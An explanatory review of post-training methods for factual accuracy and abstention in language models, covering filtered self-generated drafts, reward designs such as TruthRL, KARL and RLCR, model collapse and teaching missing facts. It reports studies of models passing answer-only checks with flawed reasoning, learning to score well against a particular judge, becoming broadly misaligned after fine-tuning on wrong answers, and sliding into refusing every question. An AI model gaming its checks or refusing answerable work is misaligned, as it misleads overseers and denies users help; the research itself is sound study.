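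Checking against an outside source is a better safeguard. Becker and colleagues also tested Evidence Rewrite without lengthening the drafts, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the check. The share of supported claims in biographies was 34.0 per cent with FLAME's unfiltered drafts and 37.8 per cent with filtered ones. Lengthening the drafts before filtering raised it to 42.3 per cent. On WildHalu, filtering raised the share from 73.0 to 79.2 per cent, and lengthening the drafts added less than one percentage point.

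Where no outside source exists, the developer can add a probe on a second model. Tan and colleagues compared probes on several models at detecting the errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeats in every sample of its answers to science questions. Qwen's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. The best second model was Llama-3.1-70B, a large model from another family, whose probe reached 0.87 alone and 0.88 when combined with Qwen's. A probe on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did worse than Qwen's on its own, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.85.

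### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Developers often filter mathematical solutions by the final answer because a program can compare answers easily. But a model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so its solution passes the filter. Training on this solution then teaches the model the invalid method along with the correct answer.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often models reach the right answer to school mathematics problems through a wrong step. They gave a base model with 70 billion parameters five solved examples and sampled 96 solutions to each problem. They fine-tuned the model on the solutions with the right final answer, then repeated the process. Human raters checked 200 of the trained model's solutions that had the right answer and found a wrong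 step in 19.8 per cent of them, compared with 11.4 per cent for a model trained on human solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often (23.5 and 22.3 per cent), so a developer who checked only final answers would have missed the difference.

But the raters often disagreed. The rate for the self-trained model is 7.9 per cent if both raters have to find an error and 31.7 per cent if one is enough. For the other model, the rates are 4.8 and 18.0 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the gap between the models is only suggestive.

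Training on final answers can make the reasoning worse even as the answers improve. Jang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice science questions, rewarding it for the right choice, and used a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge its reasoning.

| Training | Right answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Reward for right answers | 87.4% | 73.6% |
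| Reward for right answers and confident reasoning | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The model trained only on right answers started discussing every option, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. When asked at what temperature water freezes, it correctly chose 0°C but rejected another option on the false grounds that water boils at 32°F. The third version also used P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its reasoning is correct. This safeguard takes little compute, but it can't catch mistakes that the model is confident about.

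Flawed solutions make up a larger share of those kept for hard problems. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck in 1 per cent of its attempts at any problem. If it also solves an easy problem soundly 80 per cent of the time, about one kept solution in 80 is flawed. If it solves a hard problem soundly only 1 per cent of the time, half the kept solutions are flawed. A developer who keeps sampling until the model gets a hard problem right will therefore collect many flawed solutions.

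Human checks support this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that a larger share of solutions with right answers were flawed on harder benchmarks, and that drawing more samples didn't solve the problem. On competition problems, a specialised mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters had a lower share of these flawed solutions than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often.

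Some of these solutions probably come from memory. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines solutions in which the right result suddenly appears after confused or irrelevant steps. The researchers asked the model to answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely responses. These included the right answer for 83 per cent of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63 per cent of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. The model may have seen these answers in pre-training, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

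Checking the steps is the obvious safeguard. Mang and colleagues trained a grader to score each solution against criteria written for that problem. Using its scores as the RL reward cut the sudden jumps by 71 per cent compared with rewarding final answers. The share of problems from a 2024 competition that the model solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent.

Removing every flawed solution from the start may be a mistake, though. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge solutions from three models, and it classed 20 to 40 per cent of those with right answers as flawed. When they penalised flawed solutions as heavily as wrong answers during RL, the model ended up better but improved more slowly at first. They suggest that shortcuts can help a weak model improve until it learns to solve the problems properly.

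Their method gives a reward of 1 to a sound solution, 0 to a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 to a wrong answer. Training then favours solutions that score above the average for the same problem, so it encourages flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and discourages them once sound solutions are more common. For example, if a model produces one sound solution, one flawed one and six wrong answers, the average reward is (1 + 0 − 6) / 8 = −0.625, and the flawed solution's 0 is above it. If the model later produces five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5, and the flawed solutions fall below it.

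Step checks can also be wrong. Many of the models that Ding and colleagues tried as judges were too harsh and objected to trivial things such as unsimplified fractions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, was poor at finding flawed reasoning behind right answers. Newer models are probably better, but a developer should still compare a judge's verdicts with a sample checked by people.

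HALT is less exposed to this problem because its evaluator compares each step with a worked solution. The evaluator may still accept a step that appears without justification, since that step can match the worked solution exactly.

### Wrong text kept on purpose

Users may want to see a model's uncertain work, especially code, so that they can check or repair it. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* therefore describes a variant, Add-On HALT, that marks the first mistake and everything after it as uncertain instead of deleting it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-70B on mathematics, medicine and code. They left out biographies because a model could keep adding uncertain claims about a person indefinitely.

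When they scored only the unmarked fragments, correctness rose about as much as with ordinary HALT. When they scored every fragment, completeness was similar to ordinary fine-tuning. The user therefore gets a full answer and a fairly good guide to which parts to check.

However, SFT also trains the model to write the errors, because it raises the probability of every token in the target, including the wrong ones. If the marker comes before the wrong text, the model can at least learn that such text belongs after a marker, but if the marker comes afterwards, the model learns to write the wrong text like any other text.

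The developer could avoid this by masking the loss, which means leaving the wrong tokens in the target but not training the model to produce them:

L = −Σ m_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t−1)), summed over all tokens t

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t. The mask m_t is 0 for wrong text and 1 for everything else, including the markers. In an eight-line program with three wrong lines, the model would learn to write the five correct lines and to place the markers, with the wrong lines still in its context. Masking the wrong lines loses little, because the base model already wrote them without being trained to.

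Masking seems preferable in principle, but Franzmeyer and colleagues don't report a version that uses it. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same marked targets, one with the mask and one without, and counting the wrong fragments each copy leaves unmarked.

Another reason to keep an error is to teach the model to recover from it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a training method in which the model completes solutions whose openings are sometimes correct and sometimes contain a calculation mistake or an invalid inference. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A right answer after a flawed opening therefore earns the same reward whether the model found the mistake or got there by luck.

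Fixed training data could also pair errors with corrections, but the corrections have to be within the model's ability, and those written by a person or a stronger model may not be. With HALT's five drafts, a developer could take the error from one draft and the correct continuation from another. This would work only for steps that the model sometimes gets right. The developer should also mask the error so that the model learns to correct the mistake without learning to make it.

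### Repeated rounds of self-training

HALT takes its drafts from the base model and trains once. A developer could repeat the process, using the trained model to write the drafts for the next round. This risks model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on the output of earlier models.

A simple model shows how variety disappears. Suppose a developer draws five responses to a prompt and trains the model until it gives each of them equally often, then draws five new responses from the trained model and starts again. Let D be the chance that two of the model's responses differ. Two responses from the trained model copy the same training response one time in five, so on average

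D after a round = (1 − 1/5) × D before it

D falls to 33 per cent of its original value after five rounds and 11 per cent after ten. Rare responses disappear first. A true claim that appears in 10 per cent of drafts has a 59 per cent chance of being absent from all five, and once it is gone, it can't come back. Real models also learn from other prompts, so they should lose variety more slowly than this.

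Fresh data slows the loss and eventually stops it. Suppose each training response has a one in five chance of coming from a person instead, and that people's responses almost never repeat. D then settles where

1 − D = 1/5 + (4/5) × 0.8² × (1 − D)

which gives D = 0.59. The 0.8² is the chance that two different training responses both come from the model. The developer can get fresh data by adding reference answers in every round, or partly by going back to drafts from the original base model.

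Varied drafts can still be false, so the developer also has to check them in every round. If 6 per cent of a model's claims are false and the evaluator makes mistakes at a rate of 2.8 per cent, independently of its earlier ones, the next round of filtering leaves 0.2 per cent false. But an evaluator that passes a false claim once may well pass it every time, in which case more rounds won't remove it. It therefore makes sense to change the evaluator or its evidence between rounds.

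Uesato and colleagues trained a model on its own output for up to five rounds, comparing every final answer with the known solution. This cut the share of wrong final answers from 41.5 to 23.5 per cent. But the checks covered only final answers, and about a fifth of the correct ones still rested on flawed reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also discarded the samples from earlier rounds when they started from the base model, because the first rounds contained many reasoning errors. They kept the old samples when they started from a model trained on human solutions. Reusing old output therefore makes more sense when the first model is fairly good.

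### Effects outside the subject of the training data

Training on wrong answers in one narrow area can also make a model give harmful responses on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The researchers then had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several other fields, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Training on any set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. The rate was slightly higher with subtly wrong answers than with obviously wrong ones, some of which were absurd, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

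This matters for filtered drafts because the errors an evaluator misses are likely to be subtle. But every answer in these experiments' training data was wrong, whereas perhaps 6 per cent of the claims in Llama-3-70B's filtered biographies would be wrong. A wrong birth year is also much less harmful than bad medical advice.

The biggest difference may be that the wrong answers were deliberate. GPT-4o had also written the correct answers, so it could probably distinguish bad advice from good, and training on the bad advice may have taught the model to act like someone who misleads people. A model's unintended mistakes come from guesses or false information it has learned, so training on them should be less likely to teach this behavior. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A developer could test it by training one copy of a model on its own mistaken medical answers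 and another on an equal number of its deliberately wrong ones.

The risk from errors in training data probably depends on which examples are wrong as well as how many. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examines what share of incorrect data a model can tolerate in coding, finance, health and law. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5 per cent of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced a rate of 20 per cent. Both 5 per cent subsets came from the harmful data, so the results don't mean that a good dataset becomes dangerous once 5 per cent of it is bad.

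The researchers selected the examples by estimating how much each one influences the model's behaviour. A developer could use the same technique to find and delete the most harmful errors in filtered drafts. Changing the training process instead seems less reliable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a comparison of methods that penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour or mix in safe data. None of them fully prevented the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour. But a developer filtering drafts doesn't want the model to learn the errors, so can remove them.

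The risk is probably small for filtered biographies. Add-On HALT deserves more caution because it keeps much more wrong text in medicine and code, two fields where researchers have found the effect. About 16 per cent of the sentences in Llama-3-70B's medical drafts were wrong, as were 41 per cent of its lines of code. The markers may prevent the harm by presenting the errors as honest doubt, but a developer should test the trained model on unrelated prompts before relying on that.

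## Choosing between fixed data, reward training and teaching the missing knowledge

Every method described so far fixes the training targets before training starts. If the base model can't recall Edla Korvin's death year, the developer removes the year from the biography or replaces the answer with a refusal. The developer could instead score the model's own answers throughout training, so that it learns to answer only when answering earns a reward. The developer could also teach the model the missing year.

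### What fixed data holds back

The main objection to fixed data is that it limits a model to what it could do when the developer sampled it, even though training changes what the model can do. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured this change in *Gradual Learning* by sorting about 169,000 questions into the SliCK categories, fine-tuning two models on only the MaybeKnown questions, and sorting all the questions again.

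| Category before training | Qwen2-7B: moved up | Qwen2-7B: moved down | Llama-3-8B: moved up | Llama-3-8B: moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | – | 21% | – | 14% |
| MaybeKnown | 52% | 22% | 46% | 7% |
| WeaklyKnown | 31% | Not measured | 43% | Not measured |
| Unknown | 3% | – | 8% | – |

The training data contained no WeaklyKnown or Unknown questions, yet Llama-3-8B got better at 43 per cent of the WeaklyKnown ones. Refusal labels made before training would therefore have been out of date for thousands of questions. Some of these changes are noise, because facts also changed category when Li and colleagues retested the untrained model, but they attribute a large part of the changes to training.

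For Qwen2-7B, the training made recall more reliable but didn't extend it to more facts. The number of HighlyKnown facts rose from 34,426 to 49,959, but the number the model got right at least sometimes with greedy decoding fell slightly, from 71,323 to 70,624. For Llama-3-8B, the number of facts it got right at least sometimes grew by 17 per cent.

Training on fixed data also sets how cautious the model is, and each of HALT's settings needs its own training run. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) avoids this by training on questions about 500 subjects, paired with responses at different levels of factuality. Each prompt states the level, so users can later ask for the one they want. But the developer still decides in advance which claims belong at each level.

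### When a guess pays

In reward training, the developer chooses how many points a wrong answer costs. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that works equally well as a reward. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

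p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

With t = 0 there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so the expected score for guessing is p, which is never lower than the 0 for abstaining. A model that picks Korvin's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and on average it still scores higher than a model that abstains.

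The threshold for keeping a claim in the training data was F/(F + L), where F is the harm from a false claim and L is the harm from losing a true one. Setting t to this value makes the penalty F/L, so if a false answer is three times as bad as a missing true one, the developer should deduct three points for each false answer.

For any reward c for a correct answer, a for abstaining and w for a wrong one, the model should answer when

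p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The rule describes the best policy under a given reward. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

### Ranking whole responses

One early method for improving factual accuracy used fixed pairs of responses in place of a live reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced it as FactTune. They took 296 well-known people and sampled ten short biographies of each from Llama-1-7B. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and they scored the claims in one of two ways:

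- In the reference-based version, a small fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia. The biography's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
- In the version without references, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question and the base model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

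Ten biographies give 45 pairs per person, and in each pair the one with the higher score is the preferred response. Tian and colleagues then trained on the pairs with DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β × [log(P(y_w)/P₀(y_w)) − log(P(y_l)/P₀(y_l))])

The preferred response is y_w and the other is y_l. P is the probability under the model in training, and P₀ is the probability under the model at the start. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

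At 7 billion parameters, FactTune's error rate was 58 per cent lower than that of Meta's Llama-2-chat on biographies and 40 per cent lower on medical questions. Its reference-based version was the only method in the comparison that produced both more true statements and fewer false ones than ordinary SFT.

Scoring a response by the fraction of its claims that are true can penalize true claims, a problem HALT avoids. A biography with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, while a biography with a single true claim scores 1.0. DPO then treats the longer one as the worse response and lowers the probability of its nine true claims along with the false one. The number of true statements still rose in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so this may matter less in practice than it appears to. The version without references would give full marks to a false claim that the model repeats consistently,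 such as the wrong figure for dark matter that Becker and colleagues' model gave ten times out of ten.

Both responses in a preference pair should come from the model itself, since Lin and colleagues found that answers written with the help of documents worked poorly as preferred responses. Even then, the training may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports that nearly all the preference methods it tested improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biographies but did poorly on other kinds of question.

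### Scoring answers during training

Newer methods draw fresh responses from the model throughout training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. They used GRPO, a form of RL that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

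advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If six of eight responses about Korvin's birth year are wrong and two are refusals, the average reward is −0.75, so the refusals are above average and become more common. If the model later gives five right answers, two wrong ones and one refusal, the average is 0.375 and the refusal becomes less common.

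This solves the problem of stale labels, because the reward always reflects what the current model can do. Training reinforces a refusal whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group. For example, one correct answer, six wrong ones and a refusal have an average reward of −0.625, which is below the refusal's reward of 0. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe any group that contains a correct answer as discouraging abstention.

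They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions paired with web pages, and tested it on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows averages over all four datasets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, documents | Wrong, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
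| Ordinary SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| R-Tuning with refusals | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| RL, correct +1, anything else −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| RL, +1 / 0 / −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy without documents by about one point. R-Tuning, the fixed-data method, lowered that accuracy by 12 points. It also transferred badly to school mathematics, where it led the model to decline to answer 91.3 per cent of the problems. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7 per cent and got 84.6 per cent right, slightly more than before training.

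However, this is a weak test of fixed data. Wei and colleagues labelled a question with a refusal only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A question that the model gets right 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of avoiding that label, so the fixed data taught the model to attempt questions it would almost always get wrong. A fairer baseline would have used refusals for questions the model gets right less than 50 per cent of the time, which is the threshold the reward sets.

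A comparison with DPO gives better evidence that fresh samples help. Wei and colleagues scored each model as its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With documents, the untrained model averaged −16.4, DPO on fixed pairs −10.1 and RL 25.6. Rebuilding the pairs with samples from the latest model after each round raised DPO's score to 12.6 by the third round, but it fell to −2.0 in the fourth.

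The developer can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. The results below are for CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best choice, but their score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, which assumes a threshold of 50 per cent. If a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a lost correct one, the most cautious of the three models is best.

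### The slide into constant refusal

Gao and colleagues tried the same three-way reward on Natural Questions, without documents, and got much worse results. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 53.6 per cent of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 38.7 to 34.9 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 83 per cent, and its correct answers fell by about half, to 11.9 per cent. In runs with small batches, the model eventually declined every question. It can't recover from that point, because all its responses get the same reward and so have an advantage of zero.

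Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and refusals. Each of these groups pushes the model towards refusing before it has had time to get better at answering.

Their method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on whether any response in the group is correct. If one is, the question counts as answerable, and refusals get −1, like wrong answers. If none is, refusals get +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this reward and half use a simpler one that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the simpler reward, a group with no correct answers has no effect, which weakens the early push towards refusing. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question.

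These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions.

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| KARL, group-dependent reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
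| KARL, first stage with the simpler reward only | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. If the first stage rewards only correct answers, the model stops producing refusals. The second stage then has no refusals to reward, so the model never relearns to abstain.

KARL is clearly better than no training, with more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. Compared with the three-way reward, its rate of correct answers is 7.8 points higher and its rate of wrong answers is 5.2 points higher, so the three-way reward is preferable if a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as a lost correct one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that threshold is only about 0.75. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a reliability score that combines the three rates, but a developer who weighs wrong answers differently could reasonably rank the methods differently.

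The group-dependent reward also hides its threshold. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and k other responses in the group attempt an answer. A refusal earns +1 if all k are wrong and −1 otherwise, so, ignoring GRPO's rescaling, refusing has the higher expected reward when

(1 − p)^k > p

The threshold is about 20 per cent with seven other attempts and 50 per cent with only one. The more often the model already refuses a question, the more certain it has to be before answering is worthwhile. A model trained with KARL may therefore still end up refusing some questions it could sometimes answer, and the developer can't set the threshold directly.

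### When the reward is wrong

A developer can inspect fixed data and correct any mistakes before training, but in RL the judge's mistakes affect every update. Wei and colleagues normally had a large language model compare answers with the reference. When they used a simple rule-based check instead, the trained model answered 3.6 per cent of the CRAG questions wrongly and, judging from the published scores, answered none correctly and declined the rest.

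A likely reason is that rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. If the judge rejects a share m of the correct answers, a model under the three-way reward should answer only when

p > 1 / (2 × (1 − m))

With m = 0.2, the threshold rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. With m = 0.5, it reaches 100 per cent, so refusing every question becomes the best policy. A judge that accepts wrong answers lowers the threshold, to about 44 per cent if it accepts one in ten.

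A model can also learn to score well with a particular judge without becoming more accurate. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a later preference method, uses a second scorer for evaluation because the first had already scored the training pairs. Wei and colleagues' results held under three different judges.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with three outcomes suits long answers less well. For example, a biography with nine true claims and one false one is neither fully correct nor fully wrong, so HALT's fragments suit it better.

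### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

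p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. Because p² grows with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the chance of being right is 40 per cent, stating 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.16, while overstating it as 0.9 gives −0.09.

A logarithmic score for confidence sets no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes, and Damani and colleagues point out that it can encourage deliberately wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt earns less than 0 on average if its chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

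Researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 when the reward was for correct answers only. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on six other datasets. The improvement on the other datasets is large, but confidence that is off by an average of 21 percentage points is too unreliable to use when choosing a drug dose.

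A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the RL model's answers were right, came fairly close to RLCR. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. On mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But using it requires running a second large model.

Stated confidence lets each user choose a threshold after training, which neither HALT nor the three-way reward allows. But the model always answers, so someone has to check the stated confidence and act on it, or the developer has to add software that hides answers below the threshold.

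### Ways of supplying the missing fact

None of these rewards can teach the model when Korvin died if its pre-training text didn't contain the date. Putting the date in an SFT target is risky, because Gekhman and colleagues found that memorising unknown facts can make a model lose ones it already knew. There are less risky ways to teach the missing date.

**Continued pre-training** trains the model on next-token prediction over documents that contain the new facts, before any question-and-answer training. Dang and colleagues used it to teach a model facts about invented people. The model could then use the facts without a training question for each person, but it still missed almost half of the birth years in the test.

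**Staged learning** concentrates on facts that the model half knows. Li and colleagues first train on MaybeKnown facts, then re-sort the facts and train on those that are now MaybeKnown. They include a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts in each pass to limit forgetting. For Qwen2-7B, the second stage could include 6,821 facts that started as WeaklyKnown or Unknown. They report that the method increased the knowledge gained in that stage by 24 per cent. But 69,396 of the 71,855 Unknown facts were still too unfamiliar to train on after the first stage, so staged learning mainly strengthens weak knowledge and does little for facts like Korvin's death year.

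**Prerequisite learning**, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, teaches facts temporarily. The developer first trains a small set of added weights, a LoRA module, on the facts that the reference answers require. With this module frozen in place, the developer trains a second module on the answers. Because the answers no longer contain anything unfamiliar, the second module can learn how to write a biography without also learning to guess dates. The developer then removes the first module. The finished model still lacks the date of Korvin's death, but it has learned from complete, well-written answers without the usual pressure to invent. The facts used in training can even be fictitious, which makes the data cheap to produce.

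**Retrieval** puts relevant documents in the prompt without changing the model. It suits facts that change often or that the developer doesn't want to store in the model. But it doesn't stop a model from guessing. In Wei and colleagues' tests, documents raised the untrained Llama model's correct answers from 32.1 to 37.7 per cent, while wrong answers stayed at about 54 per cent. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a test or reward doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. Developers therefore need to train the model to abstain both with and without retrieval.

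### Does post-training add ability?

Franzmeyer and colleagues justify cutting hard steps from HALT's targets on the premise that fine-tuning doesn't teach new knowledge or capabilities. For facts, this is broadly right. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on general questions and rewarded only correct answers, its accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 55.8 to 66.0 per cent. The training can't have taught it biomedicine, so the model must have become better at using what it already knew. SFT on the same general questions lowered the biomedical score to 53.4 per cent.

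This supports the premise but raises a problem for HALT. If RL can draw out ten points of performance that few-shot prompts and SFT both miss, a limit estimated from few-shot drafts is too low.

For reasoning, researchers disagree about whether RL extends what a model can do. Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 10 to 60 per cent. The original model would still have had a 96 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 30 attempts, so it already had the ability. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL models usually do better with a few attempts, but their base models catch up and overtake them as the number of attempts grows. Researchers at Nvidia replied the same year that much longer RL on more varied tasks lets models solve some problems that the base model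 fails regardless of the number of attempts.

Mang and colleagues' results support the second view, since training with their reward for sound reasoning more than doubled the share of competition problems the model could solve soundly within 1,024 attempts. This increase is hard to explain if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, though 1,024 attempts can miss a solution that the model would have found once in 10,000 attempts before RL.

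The dispute matters less for the choice of training data than it might seem. HALT removes steps the model rarely gets right, whether or not it could get them right in principle. Even if Yue and colleagues are correct, RL can train a model that gets a step right one time in ten to get it right most of the time. But a model that has learned to write "Unsure from here" at that step may never attempt it again.

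Training on a stronger model's solutions challenges the premise more directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model along with small models it had fine-tuned on R1's written solutions. The training was ordinary SFT, and it made the small models much better at competition mathematics. Perhaps they could already do the necessary steps and only learned to work at greater length and check themselves. Either way, a developer who had limited the targets to the small models' own few-shot drafts would have missed this improvement. HALT's own results are similar on a smaller scale, since training on drafts instead of reference solutions made all four models worse at mathematics.

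Training on text the model did not write can also do harm. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gudibande and others, which found that fine-tuned models pick up the style of their training data more than its facts. Damani and colleagues tried a short SFT stage before RL on mathematics, using 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. On other subjects, calibration error improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. They suspect that the SFT stage made the model forget. The premise therefore seems sound for isolated facts but doubtful for methods of reasoning, which a model can learn from a few thousand good examples and apply to new problems.

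### New facts can erase learned abstention

Teaching a model new facts can undo its training to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of new facts, two invented and one drawn from news stories published after the models' training data ended. Before this fine-tuning, both models reliably said they didn't know when asked about things they couldn't know. The researchers asked such questions again afterwards, and people judged whether each response properly acknowledged the lack of knowledge.

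| Training method | Share of proper abstentions, range over both models and all three datasets |
|---|---|
| All weights | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–19% |
| Mixing in other unknown questions (replay) | 49–81% |
| SEAT | 95–100% |

Every method taught the new facts almost perfectly, but ordinary fine-tuning removed abstention altogether. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model replied that it had no information. After LoRA training on unrelated invented facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

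Kang and colleagues' account of blind guesses predicts this. The new facts are all unfamiliar and all come with confident answers, so the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

SEAT counters it in two ways. It freezes most of the model's weights, chosen at random, which limits how far the model drifts. It also copies each training example with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently from the original model. If the new fact is about Korvin, the model has to learn it while still treating an invented botanist in the same sentence as unknown. The penalty resembles the one that protected old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. SEAT needs no refusal data, but it only works if the original model already abstains well. A model that scores highly on unknowable questions may still refuse ordinary ones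 it could answer.

### Matching the method to the gap

The most useful number for choosing a method is how often the model already succeeds. If the model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, 94 per cent of groups of eight samples will contain at least one correct answer for RL to reinforce. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups will contain none, and RL can teach little except refusal. For mathematics and code with success rates near 30 per cent, RL with a reliable check is probably the best choice, and trimming the targets to what the model already does reliably would waste ability it is close to having. When the rate is near 1 per cent, training on worked solutions from a stronger model is worth trying before the developer gives up on the skill.

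For facts that the model almost never recalls, the choice depends on how much users need them and how often they change. If the facts are important and stable, as in a company's product manual, continued pre-training makes sense. If they change weekly, retrieval is better. If few users will ever ask about them, as with Korvin, teaching the model to leave them out takes the least work.

Fixed data best suits a developer who has a small budget, wants to inspect every target, or needs long answers that mix known and unknown claims. The developer samples and checks responses to each prompt once, whereas RL needs new samples and judgements throughout training. For example, one pass over Gao and colleagues' 19,200 questions with eight responses each would require 153,600 judgements. Fixed data is also the better choice for a developer without a dependable judge, because RL with a bad judge can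 teach the model to refuse everything.

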